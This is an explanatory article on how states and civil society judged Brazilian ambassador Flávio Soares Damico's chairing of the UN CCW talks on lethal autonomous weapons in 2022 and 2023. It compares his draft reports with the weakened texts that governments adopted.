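# How states and civil society judged Flávio Soares Damico's chairing of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2022–2023

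## The expert group, its rules and what a chair can do

Flávio Soares Damico, a Brazilian ambassador, chaired the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2022 and 2023. Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. UN texts call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots. In both years Damico proposed a draft report with substantive limits on the weapons, and governments adopted a much weaker one. Many campaigners and governments voiced disappointment. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject. Damico's responsibility for the result depends on the body he chaired and the rather few powers he had as chair.

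### The treaty and the talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The five protocols so far cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things, so a state that wants binding rules on autonomous weapons inside the CCW is usually asking for a sixth. The treaty had 128 member states, called High Contracting Parties, in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They make decisions at an annual meeting and, every five years, at a review conference.

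In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 review conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017, according to the timeline in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The word "experts" is slightly misleading, because any party may attend and the delegates speak for their governments. The group can only make recommendations. Its mandate, which the parties have to renew, determines what it may discuss and for how many days.

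By 2019 the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. IHL governs conduct in armed conflict. It obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. The principles left nearly all of the states' disagreements unresolved.

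### Consensus, and the powers of a chair

The GGE and the conferences above it do not vote, and they adopt nothing to which a party formally objects. The chair presents a text, delegations explain what they cannot accept, and the chair redrafts it. At the end, the chair asks whether anyone objects, and silence counts as agreement. A government that dislikes a paragraph can therefore block it without allies or a winning argument, by refusing until the chair drops the paragraph or the meeting runs out of time.

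The same rule governs the steps before and after the report. The parties must agree on the mandate by consensus, and they must confirm the rules of procedure at the start of a meeting, so a determined delegation can block proceedings early. Varella (2024) described such a case in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, written for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules only in exchange for restrictions on observers, so the parties had to hold their whole annual meeting informally. Delegations can also object to a meeting's format. After a partly online GGE session in September 2020, Russia insisted that the session had "no official status". Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that this dispute helped to postpone the parties' annual meeting,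 and that they did not settle dates and office holders until April 2021.

The GGE borrows the rules of the review conference. An early version, the UN's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), predates the set that applied to Damico but gives a good idea of the chair's powers. The presiding officer opens and closes meetings, calls on speakers, rules on points of order and may propose limits on speaking time. Interventions on procedure are limited to five minutes. A delegation can appeal against a ruling, but the ruling stands unless the conference overrules it. If overruling also takes consensus, a single friendly delegation could keep the ruling in place.

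The chair therefore has strong powers on paper, but a delegation that loses a point of order can still block the report days later, so every chair has a reason to rule gently.

The chair's more useful power is probably drafting the text that other participants must amend. The chair also decides when to circulate it and how to divide the days between general debate and line-by-line negotiation. The 2006 draft rules called for proposals to reach delegations the day before any discussion, but let the president allow later amendments. Circulating a draft early gives governments time to study it, but also gives opponents more time to prepare objections.

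A chair can also move the group into informal mode, where discussion continues outside the formal rules, as Damico did in March 2022. This can keep a procedural dispute from taking up a whole week, but informal meetings often have no interpretation, webcast or record. The group met mostly informally on the last day of the August 2021 session, and Acheson (2021), in *Disrupting denialism*, could report only that the talks "seemed to mostly consist of bickering over process".

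The 2006 draft also covers who may attend meetings. Plenary meetings are public unless the body decides otherwise, while working groups normally meet in private. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) may take part in both as an observer. Non-governmental organisations may attend the public meetings, and may speak if the presiding officer invites them and the body approves. Their access therefore depends on whether a meeting counts as public. In practice, access had been fairly open. Reaching Critical Will recalled that its representatives and others were present when the GGE negotiated and adopted its 2018 and 2019 reports, late at night and without interpreters. The chair has to rule if a delegation challenges that practice.

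Finally, a chair who cannot get agreement can publish a summary in his own name, which records the substance without committing any government to it. Russia disputed even this, and a Russian working paper on the "status" of such a summary is among the 2021 documents on the website of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

A chair cannot adopt a text over an objection, widen the mandate or add days to it. It seems fair to hold governments responsible for their own objections, and Damico responsible for what he tabled and when, how he used the time, his procedural rulings, and his choice at the end between a thin agreed report and a fuller summary of his own.

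### What divided the states

*Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a dispute in 2021 over whether existing IHL is enough. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC, among others, argued that complying with IHL takes value judgements that nobody can delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that IHL contains no explicit requirement of human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might improve compliance. Most delegations also wanted "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that refused the term, so it stayed out of the agreed language.

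Whether new rules should be legally binding is a separate question, although debates often mix the two. A government may think the law needs spelling out and still prefer a political declaration or a manual to a treaty. By 2021 the supporters of a treaty included the African Union's 55 members, the Non-Aligned Movement, Austria, Mexico and Brazil. Australia, France, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States warned, with varying firmness, against regulating too early. The United States was promoting a code of conduct. Russia opposed any new norms but could accept a non-binding compendium of existing law.

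The United States argued that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree first on the limits and then on the type of document. Treaty supporters answered that codifying IHL is one of the CCW's purposes. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's chapter on the following year, Boulanin recorded both arguments and found the positions closer on substance than on form.

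The two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others, had brought states closer together. The prohibition with the widest support covered weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. Using those is already unlawful, so a state that thinks existing law is sufficient can easily accept that version. Others wanted the prohibition to include weapons with inherently unpredictable behaviour, weapons without "meaningful human control", or weapons that target people. Two governments could therefore both endorse "two tiers" with quite different rules in mind, and without agreeing to a treaty.

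### Who judged the talks

The organisations whose verdicts matter most here all wanted binding rules, so they were not neutral about a report that lacked them. Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) again urged the parties to mandate negotiations on a legal instrument. Reaching Critical Will shares that aim and publishes the *CCW Report*, a running account of the meetings with editorials by Ray Acheson. Acheson is impatient with the consensus rule and prefers treaty-making in forums where no single state has a veto.

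Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, concentrates on the content of the rules. Its director, Moyes (2021), welcomed the convergence on prohibitions plus regulations as "a major political achievement" in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*. The organisation can also see value in talks that fall short of negotiation. Its *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) treated a later, non-binding GGE text as groundwork for a treaty with broad membership. Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses worldwide, also wants a treaty and prepared the campaign's proposed treaty elements with a Harvard law clinic.

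These four sources are not independent of one another. The participant list in the UN's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) includes Article 36, Human Rights Watch and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom in the Stop Killer Robots delegation. SIPRI's researchers are not part of the campaign, but Boulanin's chapter relies on Acheson's reports for several points about what happened in the meetings.

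The ICRC is a different kind of observer, with a role under the Geneva Conventions that includes visiting prisoners of war. It also works to promote and develop IHL, and tends to avoid criticising governments by name. In May 2021 it called for new binding rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and strictly limit the rest. Bruun considered the ICRC a significant addition to the supporters of a treaty, though its position did not persuade the major military powers.

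### The failure of 2021 and the choice of Damico

Damico's predecessor, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, had better conditions. The GGE met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year, with the review conference in December as a deadline. Pecsteen circulated a paper of possible recommendations and revised it repeatedly. He proposed separating "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons, following a French and German idea, but several delegations doubted that regulators could draw such a line.

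Under his plan for the review conference, the parties would record the progress so far in a political declaration and give the GGE a new mandate to work towards an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States thought the declaration went too far. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought a declaration confined to the guiding principles would be too weak. Russia rejected the proposed mandate altogether and wanted the old wording renewed.

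On the final day, 8 December, the group dropped the substance from its report. Pecsteen turned his draft into a chair's summary on his sole responsibility, and the group made no recommendation about its own future. Accounts of who was to blame differ. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) named the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. Boulanin attributed much of the failure to Russia and "a handful of other delegations", India and Cuba in particular. The accounts may differ partly because states were objecting to different parts of the plan. Cuba was on record in favour of a treaty, so opposing a chair's draft did not always mean opposing binding rules.

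The review conference opened five days later. Delegations worked out a mandate largely behind closed doors, and it mostly repeated the previous one. The GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with no instruction to negotiate. It had ten days of meetings for 2022, half as many as Pecsteen had had. Austria said the logic of "something being better than nothing" was not very convincing on this issue. Acheson (2021), in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, did not blame the chairs of the GGE or the conference, but "the handful of heavily militarised states" that would not allow a meaningful outcome.

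Again, the blame fell on more than one side. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others had blocked the move towards binding rules. Sixteen states, including Brazil and Belgium, issued a joint statement against the abuse of consensus, which Boulanin interpreted as aimed at Russia. Brazil went further in a statement with Chile and Mexico. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that the three explicitly said they would consider pursuing a treaty outside the CCW.

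Eight weeks later, on 11 February 2022, the parties designated Damico as the next chair. He was Brazil's special representative to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing disarmament forum in Geneva. They used a written silence procedure, in which a name is circulated to all parties and stands unless one of them objects in time. The official report gives no reason for choosing Brazil. Such posts may not attract many candidates. Ahead of the 2026 review conference, Reaching Critical Will observed that it seemed difficult to find a delegation willing to preside.

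The procedure shows that no party, including Russia, formally opposed Damico, although his government had just taken a public position on both the treaty and the consensus rule. He had a little over three weeks to prepare for his first session, on 7 March, and Russia invaded Ukraine during that time.

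## 2022: a draft stripped on the last day

### March: two days on the agenda

Damico opened his first session on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most delegations condemned the invasion in their opening statements, and Russia refused to adopt the agenda. According to Boulanin, Russia wanted the session postponed and argued, among other things, that Western sanctions discriminated against it because some of its experts could not fly directly from Moscow to Geneva. Acheson (2022) recorded the replies in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*. Switzerland said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. Germany said Russia had chosen not to send anyone from Moscow. The United Kingdom pointed out that covid rules had kept it and a few others away from the review conference in December, and that they had not held up the conference.

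Without an agenda, the group could not formally discuss anything. After two days, Damico made the meetings informal for the remaining three, and the webcast stopped at Russia's insistence. Delegations then discussed three written proposals: voluntary good practices from the United States and five allies, a British plan for a manual on how international humanitarian law applies, and a ten-state "roadmap" towards a new protocol. Damico also tabled his own guiding questions. The Russian delegation mostly kept silent.

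Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) counts even the informal days as largely lost, because they took place behind closed doors and had no procedural significance. That seems a little harsh, since the likely alternative was three more days of argument about the agenda, in a year with only ten days of talks. But the informality did let Russia argue in July that the March discussions could not appear in the group's report.

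On the last afternoon, Switzerland read out a statement on behalf of 23 states. They called for agreed rules, limits and prohibitions, and warned that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if its talks produced substantive results.

Damico then held three rounds of virtual consultations, in late April, early June and late June. Varella and Pytlak (2022) reported in *Building a foundation to protect humanity* that the last round dealt with identifying and reducing risks and with good practice in how people and machines work together. The meetings had no formal standing, but they kept the proposals under discussion, and more proposals arrived before July.

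### The July draft

The group reconvened on 25 July, and this time it adopted its agenda on the first morning. Damico had a draft report ready. He had scheduled "adoption of the report" for every session from Monday afternoon to Friday evening, so he had evidently decided to spend the week negotiating a text.

The conclusions were the most important part of the draft. Boulanin describes paragraphs on limits and requirements for the design and use of autonomous weapons, on the human control or judgement that IHL requires, and on states' responsibility for wrongful acts. *Comments by Richard Moyes, Article 36* (2022), a statement Moyes made to the group on the Tuesday, gives more detail. Operators would have to understand the weapon they were using, including what might cause it to attack an unintended target. They would also have to limit where and for how long it could operate, because otherwise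 they could not make a real legal judgement about an attack. Weapons that nobody could use lawfully should be prohibited.

This was modest by the standards of the treaty's supporters. Moyes described the prohibition as covering weapons whose use was already illegal. *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems* (Acheson 2022) reported similar complaints from the Wednesday debate. Ireland said that "weapons that are illegal are illegal" would satisfy neither the mandate nor the public. Chile and Mexico did not want risk-reduction measures treated as a separate category from prohibitions and regulations. Pakistan worried that such measures implied that the weapons could be used lawfully, which the group had not settled.

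These complaints came mostly from governments that wanted more, and they did not stop the work. Many delegations welcomed the chair's attempt at compromise, and Boulanin found the discussions "intense, yet generally constructive". Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022) reports that nearly all states engaged constructively with the text for four days.

Russia, Cuba and, to some extent, India remained critical of most of Damico's draft. Russia saw no legal basis for any new restrictions, and in its working paper it praised autonomous weapons for being immune to panic and revenge. India and the United States also argued that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Cuba disagreed strongly, and its delegation said on the first day that "there are no good weapons", according to Acheson's *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at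 the GGE on autonomous weapons* (2022). Cuba also criticised Russia's paper for neglecting the responsibility of states. Cuba sometimes supported Russia on procedure but held nearly the opposite view of the weapons, so its objections to the draft probably had different motives.

Another dispute was over whether to call the CCW "the" or "an" appropriate forum for the subject. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden had submitted a joint paper supporting the two-tier approach. (The official list of documents adds Italy.) They also wanted the group to affirm that the CCW "remains the appropriate forum", and Damico put this into paragraph 15 of his draft. The guiding principles of 2019 say only "an". The difference mattered a lot to campaigners who were already thinking about negotiations elsewhere. Moyes asked the seven states whether they really meant to reopen an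 agreed principle or had just drafted loosely.

In August Moyes returned to the episode in Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022), writing that the proposal had failed to win American support and had wasted half a day. Damico is partly responsible, since he put the phrase ahead of the substantive paragraphs. But he was trying to keep seven broadly sympathetic governments behind his text, and it did not fail because of the lost half day.

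### Thursday and Friday

On Thursday 28 July the group spent much of the afternoon debating how its report should describe the year's work. Russia wanted the report to say that nobody had objected to the informal format in March, although delegations had argued about it for two days. It also wanted 25 and 26 July listed as the only days of substantive discussion. The United States suggested explaining in the report why the March talks had been informal, but Russia objected to that too, according to Acheson's *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* (2022). Damico held informal consultations on the matter that evening.

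Russia largely got its way. The report that the group adopted the next day dates discussion of the substantive agenda item to 25 and 26 July, and mentions the March meetings only as having taken place "in an informal format".

Earlier on Thursday, Russia and India had interrupted a non-governmental organisation that was commenting on the draft. Russia argued that rule 49 of the rules of procedure did not provide for observers to propose changes to a text. Mexico replied that it could remember no meeting at which civil society had been unable to comment on the report. Austria, Canada, France, Germany, the United States and others sided with Mexico, and Damico ruled that the speaker could continue. Given that support, the group was unlikely to overrule him, but the ruling mattered the next day.

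On Friday Damico met privately with delegations, including Russia's. At 17:15, less than an hour before the formal end of the session, he presented a new text. It no longer included the sections on prohibitions and regulations, or a reference to the risks of autonomous weapons that, according to Stop Killer Robots, delegations had already agreed to.

The interpreters had to leave, so the meeting moved to another room without a webcast. Russia declared this meeting informal and demanded that civil society leave. At least a dozen states objected, including Pakistan, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Damico stood by his ruling. Russia then refused to let anyone amend the new text, and Stop Killer Robots complained that delegations could not even correct the grammar. The group adopted the report at about 22:00, "as orally amended" according to the UN record, so some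 change must have been accepted.

The decisive talks were private, so outsiders cannot tell which delegation struck out which paragraph. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists three versions of the draft: the original of 25 July, a revision of the two introductory sections on 28 July, and a complete revision on 29 July. If the list is complete, Damico never circulated a compromise version of the conclusions, and governments went from the full text to the stripped one in a single step, with 45 minutes of interpretation left.

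An earlier revision might have forced the objectors to explain themselves in public, though it might also have changed nothing, given how Russia behaved that evening. Damico could instead have let the agreed report fail and issued his draft as a chair's summary, as his predecessor had done in 2021. He gained fairly little by securing an agreed report. The group's recommendation to continue its work was useful, but the parties had renewed the mandate in December 2021 without one.

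### What was lost

Boulanin, Moyes, Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2022) describe the draft, so the two texts can be compared.

| Subject | Draft of 25 July | Report adopted on 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Ban on weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL | None, except as one of the proposals discussed |
| Other autonomous weapons | Operators must understand the weapon and limit where and for how long it operates | No limits |
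| Human control | IHL requires human judgement and control suited to the context | Neither term in the conclusions; humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL |
| Risks | Recognised, with measures to reduce them | No mention |
| State responsibility | States are responsible for internationally wrongful acts | Kept |
| Forum | The CCW "remains the appropriate forum" | No mention |

Most of what remained in the final report was law that no government disputed. The group also listed the options that delegations had presented, from legally binding instruments to "the option that no further legal measures are needed". The list did not indicate how much support each option had, so the report no longer recorded that a majority favoured binding rules. It also omitted Damico's conclusions.

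The recommended mandate for 2023 was nearly the same as the one for 2022, except that the group would "intensify the consideration of proposals" instead of "consider proposals". Most delegations had wanted the mandate to mention the two-tier approach. The number of meeting days remained undecided. Germany had proposed 20, and Russia wanted ten. At least 14 other states supported Germany's proposal, including the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. The American delegation argued that the group had concrete proposals to analyse for the first time in nine years.

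### The verdicts

Campaigners blamed Russia, the CCW and the governments that kept defending the CCW, but hardly anyone blamed Damico. In an article, Stop Killer Robots declared the CCW "a failed forum" and called states that insisted on staying there complicit in the deadlock. It was criticising the consensus rule more than the week's diplomacy, since it also described four constructive days and saw the chair's draft as a possible basis for a treaty. It credited Damico with preventing a dangerous precedent by refusing to expel civil society.

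In *Road to nowhere*, Acheson (2022) called the adopted document "another hollowed out report". Acheson thought the original draft had addressed many of the key elements of a legal response, and held "a tiny handful of states" responsible for the deletions. Acheson also described Russia's attempt to remove civil society as, among other things, an assault on "the Chair's leadership". The article did not address whether the Chair should have produced a different text on Friday.

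The ICRC did not say who was to blame. It regretted that the conclusions neither acknowledged the specific challenges of these weapons nor offered any direction on dealing with them, and it mentioned "the tireless efforts of the Chair". Diplomats routinely thank chairs, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of how the ICRC judged Damico's chairing. Its approval of the draft is better evidence. The ICRC identified three points in the draft as common ground to build on: the need for human judgement and control, the recognition that some autonomous weapons must never be used, and limits on the others.

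Moyes blamed Russia more bluntly, writing that it had effectively vetoed Damico's "succinct but valuable" conclusions by running down the clock until "all of the Chair's constructive efforts" were abandoned. He criticized Norway, the Netherlands and Germany almost as harshly for tying themselves to a forum where Russia could stop them, despite their political commitments at home to act on autonomous weapons. He also doubted that Brazil would want to chair the group again, or that anyone else would be eager to, but Damico returned as chair in 2023.

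In the autumn, Human Rights Watch treated the whole year as evidence against the CCW. It blamed the lack of a common purpose, the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines and the threats to civil society's participation. It reported Damico's rulings without assessing him. It also named both the United States and Russia among the states that had used consensus to block regulation. That fairly describes the longer dispute over a treaty, but it fits July 2022 less well, because the American delegation defended civil society and asked for more days of talks that month.

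### November: ten days

The High Contracting Parties briefly considered the report at their annual meeting in Geneva on 16–18 November 2022, chaired by a Polish ambassador. India supported further talks, and its ambassador called agreed definitions critical and declined to prejudge the outcome (Ray, 2022, *National Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray*). According to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022), a few other states proposed largely irrelevant amendments.

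The remaining issue was the number of meeting days. Human Rights Watch had described the Russian position as a proposal to cut the talks from 20 days to ten, but the group had met for only ten in 2022, so Russia was proposing to keep the same number. The formal meeting ended without agreement at six on Friday evening, and the parties moved to another room with no webcast or interpreters.

Russia again demanded that civil society representatives leave, and a range of states again objected. This time the chair agreed to Russia's demand and asked the representatives to go. Several hours later the parties settled on ten days of talks for 2023, from 6 to 10 March and from 15 to 19 May.

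## 2023: a thin agreement and a closed room

### March: convergence, with reservations

Damico started the year with an online consultation on 20 February, where he asked delegations to present their proposals, compare them and then look for common themes. Uruguay hoped the group would adopt more than a procedural report this time, according to *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation* (Varella, 2023). The group met on 6 March and adopted its agenda the same day, so Damico had the full week of talks that Russia had denied him a year earlier.

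Damico ended the week fairly hopeful. In *Closing remarks of the Chair* (Damico, 2023), he saw convergence in several areas and thought delegations were close enough on responsibility and accountability to reach some conclusions that year. He was more doubtful about a definition of the weapons, because it might leave out future types. He also admitted that some delegations still resisted the two-tier approach because they feared a ban would stigmatise new technologies without a clear technical basis.

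To get around this, he recast the prohibition as a "positive commitment". Governments would promise not to develop or use systems whose operation humans cannot control or supervise, without having to agree on a category of forbidden weapons. For all other autonomous weapons, they would commit to limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and to being able to step in and switch the system off. This might have had much the same practical effect as a ban plus regulations, and states would still have had to agree on what counts as control. But a government that disliked the word "prohibition" could perhaps have signed up to it.

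Damico told delegates that he had learned from past mistakes and hoped that any others would be "new mistakes". He did not list the old ones, but the last-minute redrafting of July 2022 seems to have been among them, because this time he promised to share parts of the draft before two more online consultations, on 20 April and 2 May. The full draft is dated 6 May, nine days before the second session.

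Campaigners expected less from the May session. In *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, Moyes and Sohrabi (2023) praised the tone of the March session but noted that several states had quietly said at the end that their positions had not changed. They predicted an elaborate "blame game". In *Taking on the War-Builders*, Acheson (2023) reported that Israel denied that IHL requires human control. Russia would accept a prohibition only on weapons so destructive that no use of them could comply with IHL. It argued that, since highly autonomous weapons were already in service, all such weapons might be lawful to use in some circumstances.

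### The draft and its supporters

When the group reconvened on 15 May, Damico's draft had wide support. In Germany and the Philippines' joint statement, *Translating the Progress at the GGE LAWS into a Substantive Outcome* (2023), 52 states called the draft "a very good basis for discussion" and expressed "full confidence" in his leadership. They included the United States and the United Kingdom, but not Russia, China, India or Israel. The statement is the clearest endorsement of Damico by governments in either year, but it came on the first day, before negotiations on the text began.

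Other governments thought the draft too modest, and some called it a minimum, as Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) records. The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, called the draft an "excellent basis" in *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva* (2023), but wanted an explicit reference to human judgement and control. Sri Lanka (2023) regretted that the key paragraph mentioned only IHL and left out ethics, human dignity and human rights law. It also wanted states to stop developing uncontrollable weapons, while the draft would have stopped only their deployment and use.

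In *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, SIPRI's chapter on 2023, Boulanin reports that at least 13 states criticised the paragraph on prohibitions for not mentioning ethics and human control. They included Austria, Cuba, Pakistan and Sweden, as well as Germany and the Philippines, which had just delivered the joint statement. Boulanin attributes the omission to a lack of support in the group. So Damico had already scaled back his aims before the negotiation began, and he still lost most of the text.

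### What the group removed

The table compares Damico's draft report for the Group of Governmental Experts (2023) with the text the group adopted, published in French as *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023).

| Subject | Damico's draft, 6 May | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons | Those that, once activated, can identify, select, track and attack targets without further human intervention | No description; a future one should allow for new technology |
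| Prohibition | No deployment or use if nobody can anticipate and control the effects of attacks as IHL requires | No use of weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL |
| Predictability and traceability | Measures, "where appropriate", to make systems predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable | No mention |
| Limits on operation | Measures, "where appropriate", to limit targets, duration, area and scale, with self-destruct or similar mechanisms | States should limit targets, duration, area and scale if necessary |
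| Interruption | Those responsible must be able, "where feasible", to interrupt, disable or otherwise control the system | Control is needed to comply with international law |
| Accountability | Chain of command, attribution of responsibility, training, reporting and investigation of incidents | Training and instructions for operators |
| Risks | Assessment and reduction of risks, including bias and excessive trust in the machine | No such measures |
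| Next mandate | Develop "a single set of measures" by consensus | Left to the parties' annual meeting in November |

The draft was also hedged, as the quoted phrases show. Unlike in July 2022, much of the argument took place in recorded meetings, so Boulanin could trace many objections to particular governments.

Damico had described the weapons in language close to the most common working definition, partly to satisfy Türkiye and India, which wanted conceptual clarity. China and Russia opposed the description. China found the wording unclear, and Russia said the group had not discussed the matter enough. The topic had drawn 57 speakers in March, more than any other, but the discussion had not produced agreement, as Damico said at the time.

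Austria, Cuba and Ecuador wanted to extend the proposed ban to any weapon that could not be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. The United States replied that existing IHL does not contain these terms. Russia wanted to delete the whole sentence containing the ban.

Damico had also written in a later paragraph that designers and users should ensure the same five qualities. The United States and the United Kingdom led the opposition to it, joined by Russia and Israel, again arguing that IHL does not require these qualities. Yet the Pentagon had included traceability and reliability in its own principles for military AI in 2020, and the American and British governments had just supported a joint statement that named understandability and explainability as subjects for further work. These positions are not strictly contradictory, since a government can follow a policy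 at home without wanting it as an international standard, but they suggest that the two governments objected more to the obligation than to the idea. Austria and Mexico replied, as treaty supporters usually did, that the CCW exists to develop IHL further.

American and British delegates made a similar argument against requiring the ability to interrupt a system. They said that IHL does not oblige anyone to be able to stop a weapon after launch, and that the draft would have set a higher standard than other weapons have to meet. After several revisions and informal consultations, the group settled for an abstract statement that control is needed to comply with the law. On 18 May, Austria regretted that the group had dropped "human" before "control". Boulanin considers this the concession that kept "control" in the list at all.

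In March, Damico had been most confident about agreement on accountability, but he misjudged it. Russia said that each state should decide on its own accountability measures and that no common standard was needed. India disliked the language on attributing responsibility and opposed the mechanism for investigating incidents. Of the accountability measures, only training survived. Just 20 speakers had addressed accountability in March, the fewest for any of the six topics, so the agreement he sensed may have partly reflected a lack of attention.

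He came closer on legal reviews, the checks that states make before adopting a new weapon. In March he had suggested voluntary exchanges of good practice that respected national security and commercial secrets, and the group adopted nearly that. The adopted text left out the draft's list of things to check in a review. Acheson (2023) complained in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* that a state whose review finds a weapon unlawful need only share best practices about it. That is overstated, because another paragraph of the report rules out using such a weapon, but nothing in the report would stop the state from developing it.

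Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines wanted a mandate to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument. The United States thought the existing mandate still had unused possibilities and, with a few others, questioned Damico's compromise of "a single set of measures". The group left the decision to the November meeting, where the parties eventually agreed on new wording and ten more days a year.

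### Why critics called the ban circular

Like the ban in Damico's 2022 draft, the surviving prohibition forbids only what is already unlawful and gives governments no test for recognising the weapons concerned. Damico's May 2023 wording also referred back to IHL, but a military lawyer could use it to check whether the people using the weapon could anticipate and control its effects.

The loss is greater if one accepts Russia's argument from March. If every autonomous weapon might be lawful in some circumstances, such as against a warship far from any civilian, then a prohibition on weapons incapable of lawful use covers nothing. The ICRC similarly noted that the wording arguably misses weapons that are unlawful in some circumstances but not all. It added that a ban on use alone does not prevent the development of weapons that are unlawful by design.

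### Thursday evening to Saturday morning

Observers had less chance to speak in 2023 than in July 2022, when Damico ruled that a campaigner could finish commenting on his text. Stop Killer Robots reports that neither civil society nor the ICRC could comment on the 2023 draft, and that Russia interrupted the European Union several times until the EU could not speak at all.

The formal meeting ended at six on Thursday 18 May. Damico then invited selected states to a long informal meeting about the report's content. According to Stop Killer Robots, these private talks continued throughout Friday, unrecorded, and the militarised states used them to strip the draft.

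This account is partly wrong about Friday. The speaker log in the United Nations' *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2023), whose title gives the wrong year, shows a recorded meeting from 10:10 to 13:04. Russia, the United States, Austria, India and many others spoke, and every speaker identified in the log was either the chair or a state. UN Web TV's *9th Meeting, 2nd Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists a second reading of all five parts of the report for that morning. A video of the afternoon meeting runs for almost three hours, though delegates may not have been negotiating on camera all that time. The public could therefore follow at least some of Friday's argument, but not Thursday night's talks or, more importantly, the final hours.

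At 17:50 on Friday, Damico returned the group to formal mode with ten minutes left. When the time ran out, the talks became informal again, and Russia demanded that the representatives of civil society and the ICRC leave the room. Many states objected, as they had in 2022, but this time Damico ruled that the representatives had to go. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) adds that observer states and international organisations were also excluded. The remaining delegations talked until about one on Saturday morning and adopted the report, which dates its adoption to Friday 19 May.

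In their accounts, the campaigners do not say why Damico reversed his July 2022 ruling, and neither he nor Brazil appears to have explained it publicly. He may have been following a more recent precedent, since the Polish chair of the annual meeting in November 2022 had given in to the same Russian demand. He may also have remembered that after his own ruling, Russia refused to let anyone amend the report. With the observers gone, Russia accepted a somewhat fuller text, but there is no evidence of a bargain.

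Whatever the reason, Damico had more control over the decision about the observers than over most of the deletions. He could not keep a paragraph that Russia or the United States rejected, but he could have ruled in favour of the observers. So many states supported them that the group would have been unlikely to overrule him, though Russia would probably then have refused to agree to the report.

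Damico's draft would also have annexed a summary of the discussions, prepared on his own responsibility. Either he dropped it or the group removed it, and the adopted report annexes only a list of documents. A summary could have recorded, for example, that most delegations supported predictability and traceability, which the conclusions omit.

### Judging the result

Stop Killer Robots called the report "meaningless". It argued that the paragraph on limits might even weaken existing law, because it lets states decide for themselves whether any limits are necessary. The ICRC considers the same limits necessary for users to comply with IHL, which partly supports the complaint. But the paragraph begins by saying that states must meet their legal obligations throughout a weapon's life, so it seems unlikely to excuse an unlawful attack.

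Stop Killer Robots described Damico's ruling and private meetings plainly but did not single him out for blame. It spoke of "a collective failure" in which all states had accepted the position of the most regressive ones. Acheson's editorial did not mention the chair. Acheson objected to caveats that "turn commitments into suggestions" and accused Russia and the United States of using different tactics to stall while their industries developed the weapons. Acheson concluded that governments should leave the CCW and negotiate a ban elsewhere, even without the states building these weapons.

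The ICRC and Boulanin were less dismissive, although both found the ban itself empty. The ICRC wrote that the group had set out "a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations" that could become the basis for new rules. It said the structure would need much more detail, such as restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, like tanks, and keeping the weapons away from civilians. It suggested that some of this detail could come from proposals that had been in Damico's draft. Boulanin found the conclusions "much slimmer than originally intended" but still in the spirit of the two-tier approach.

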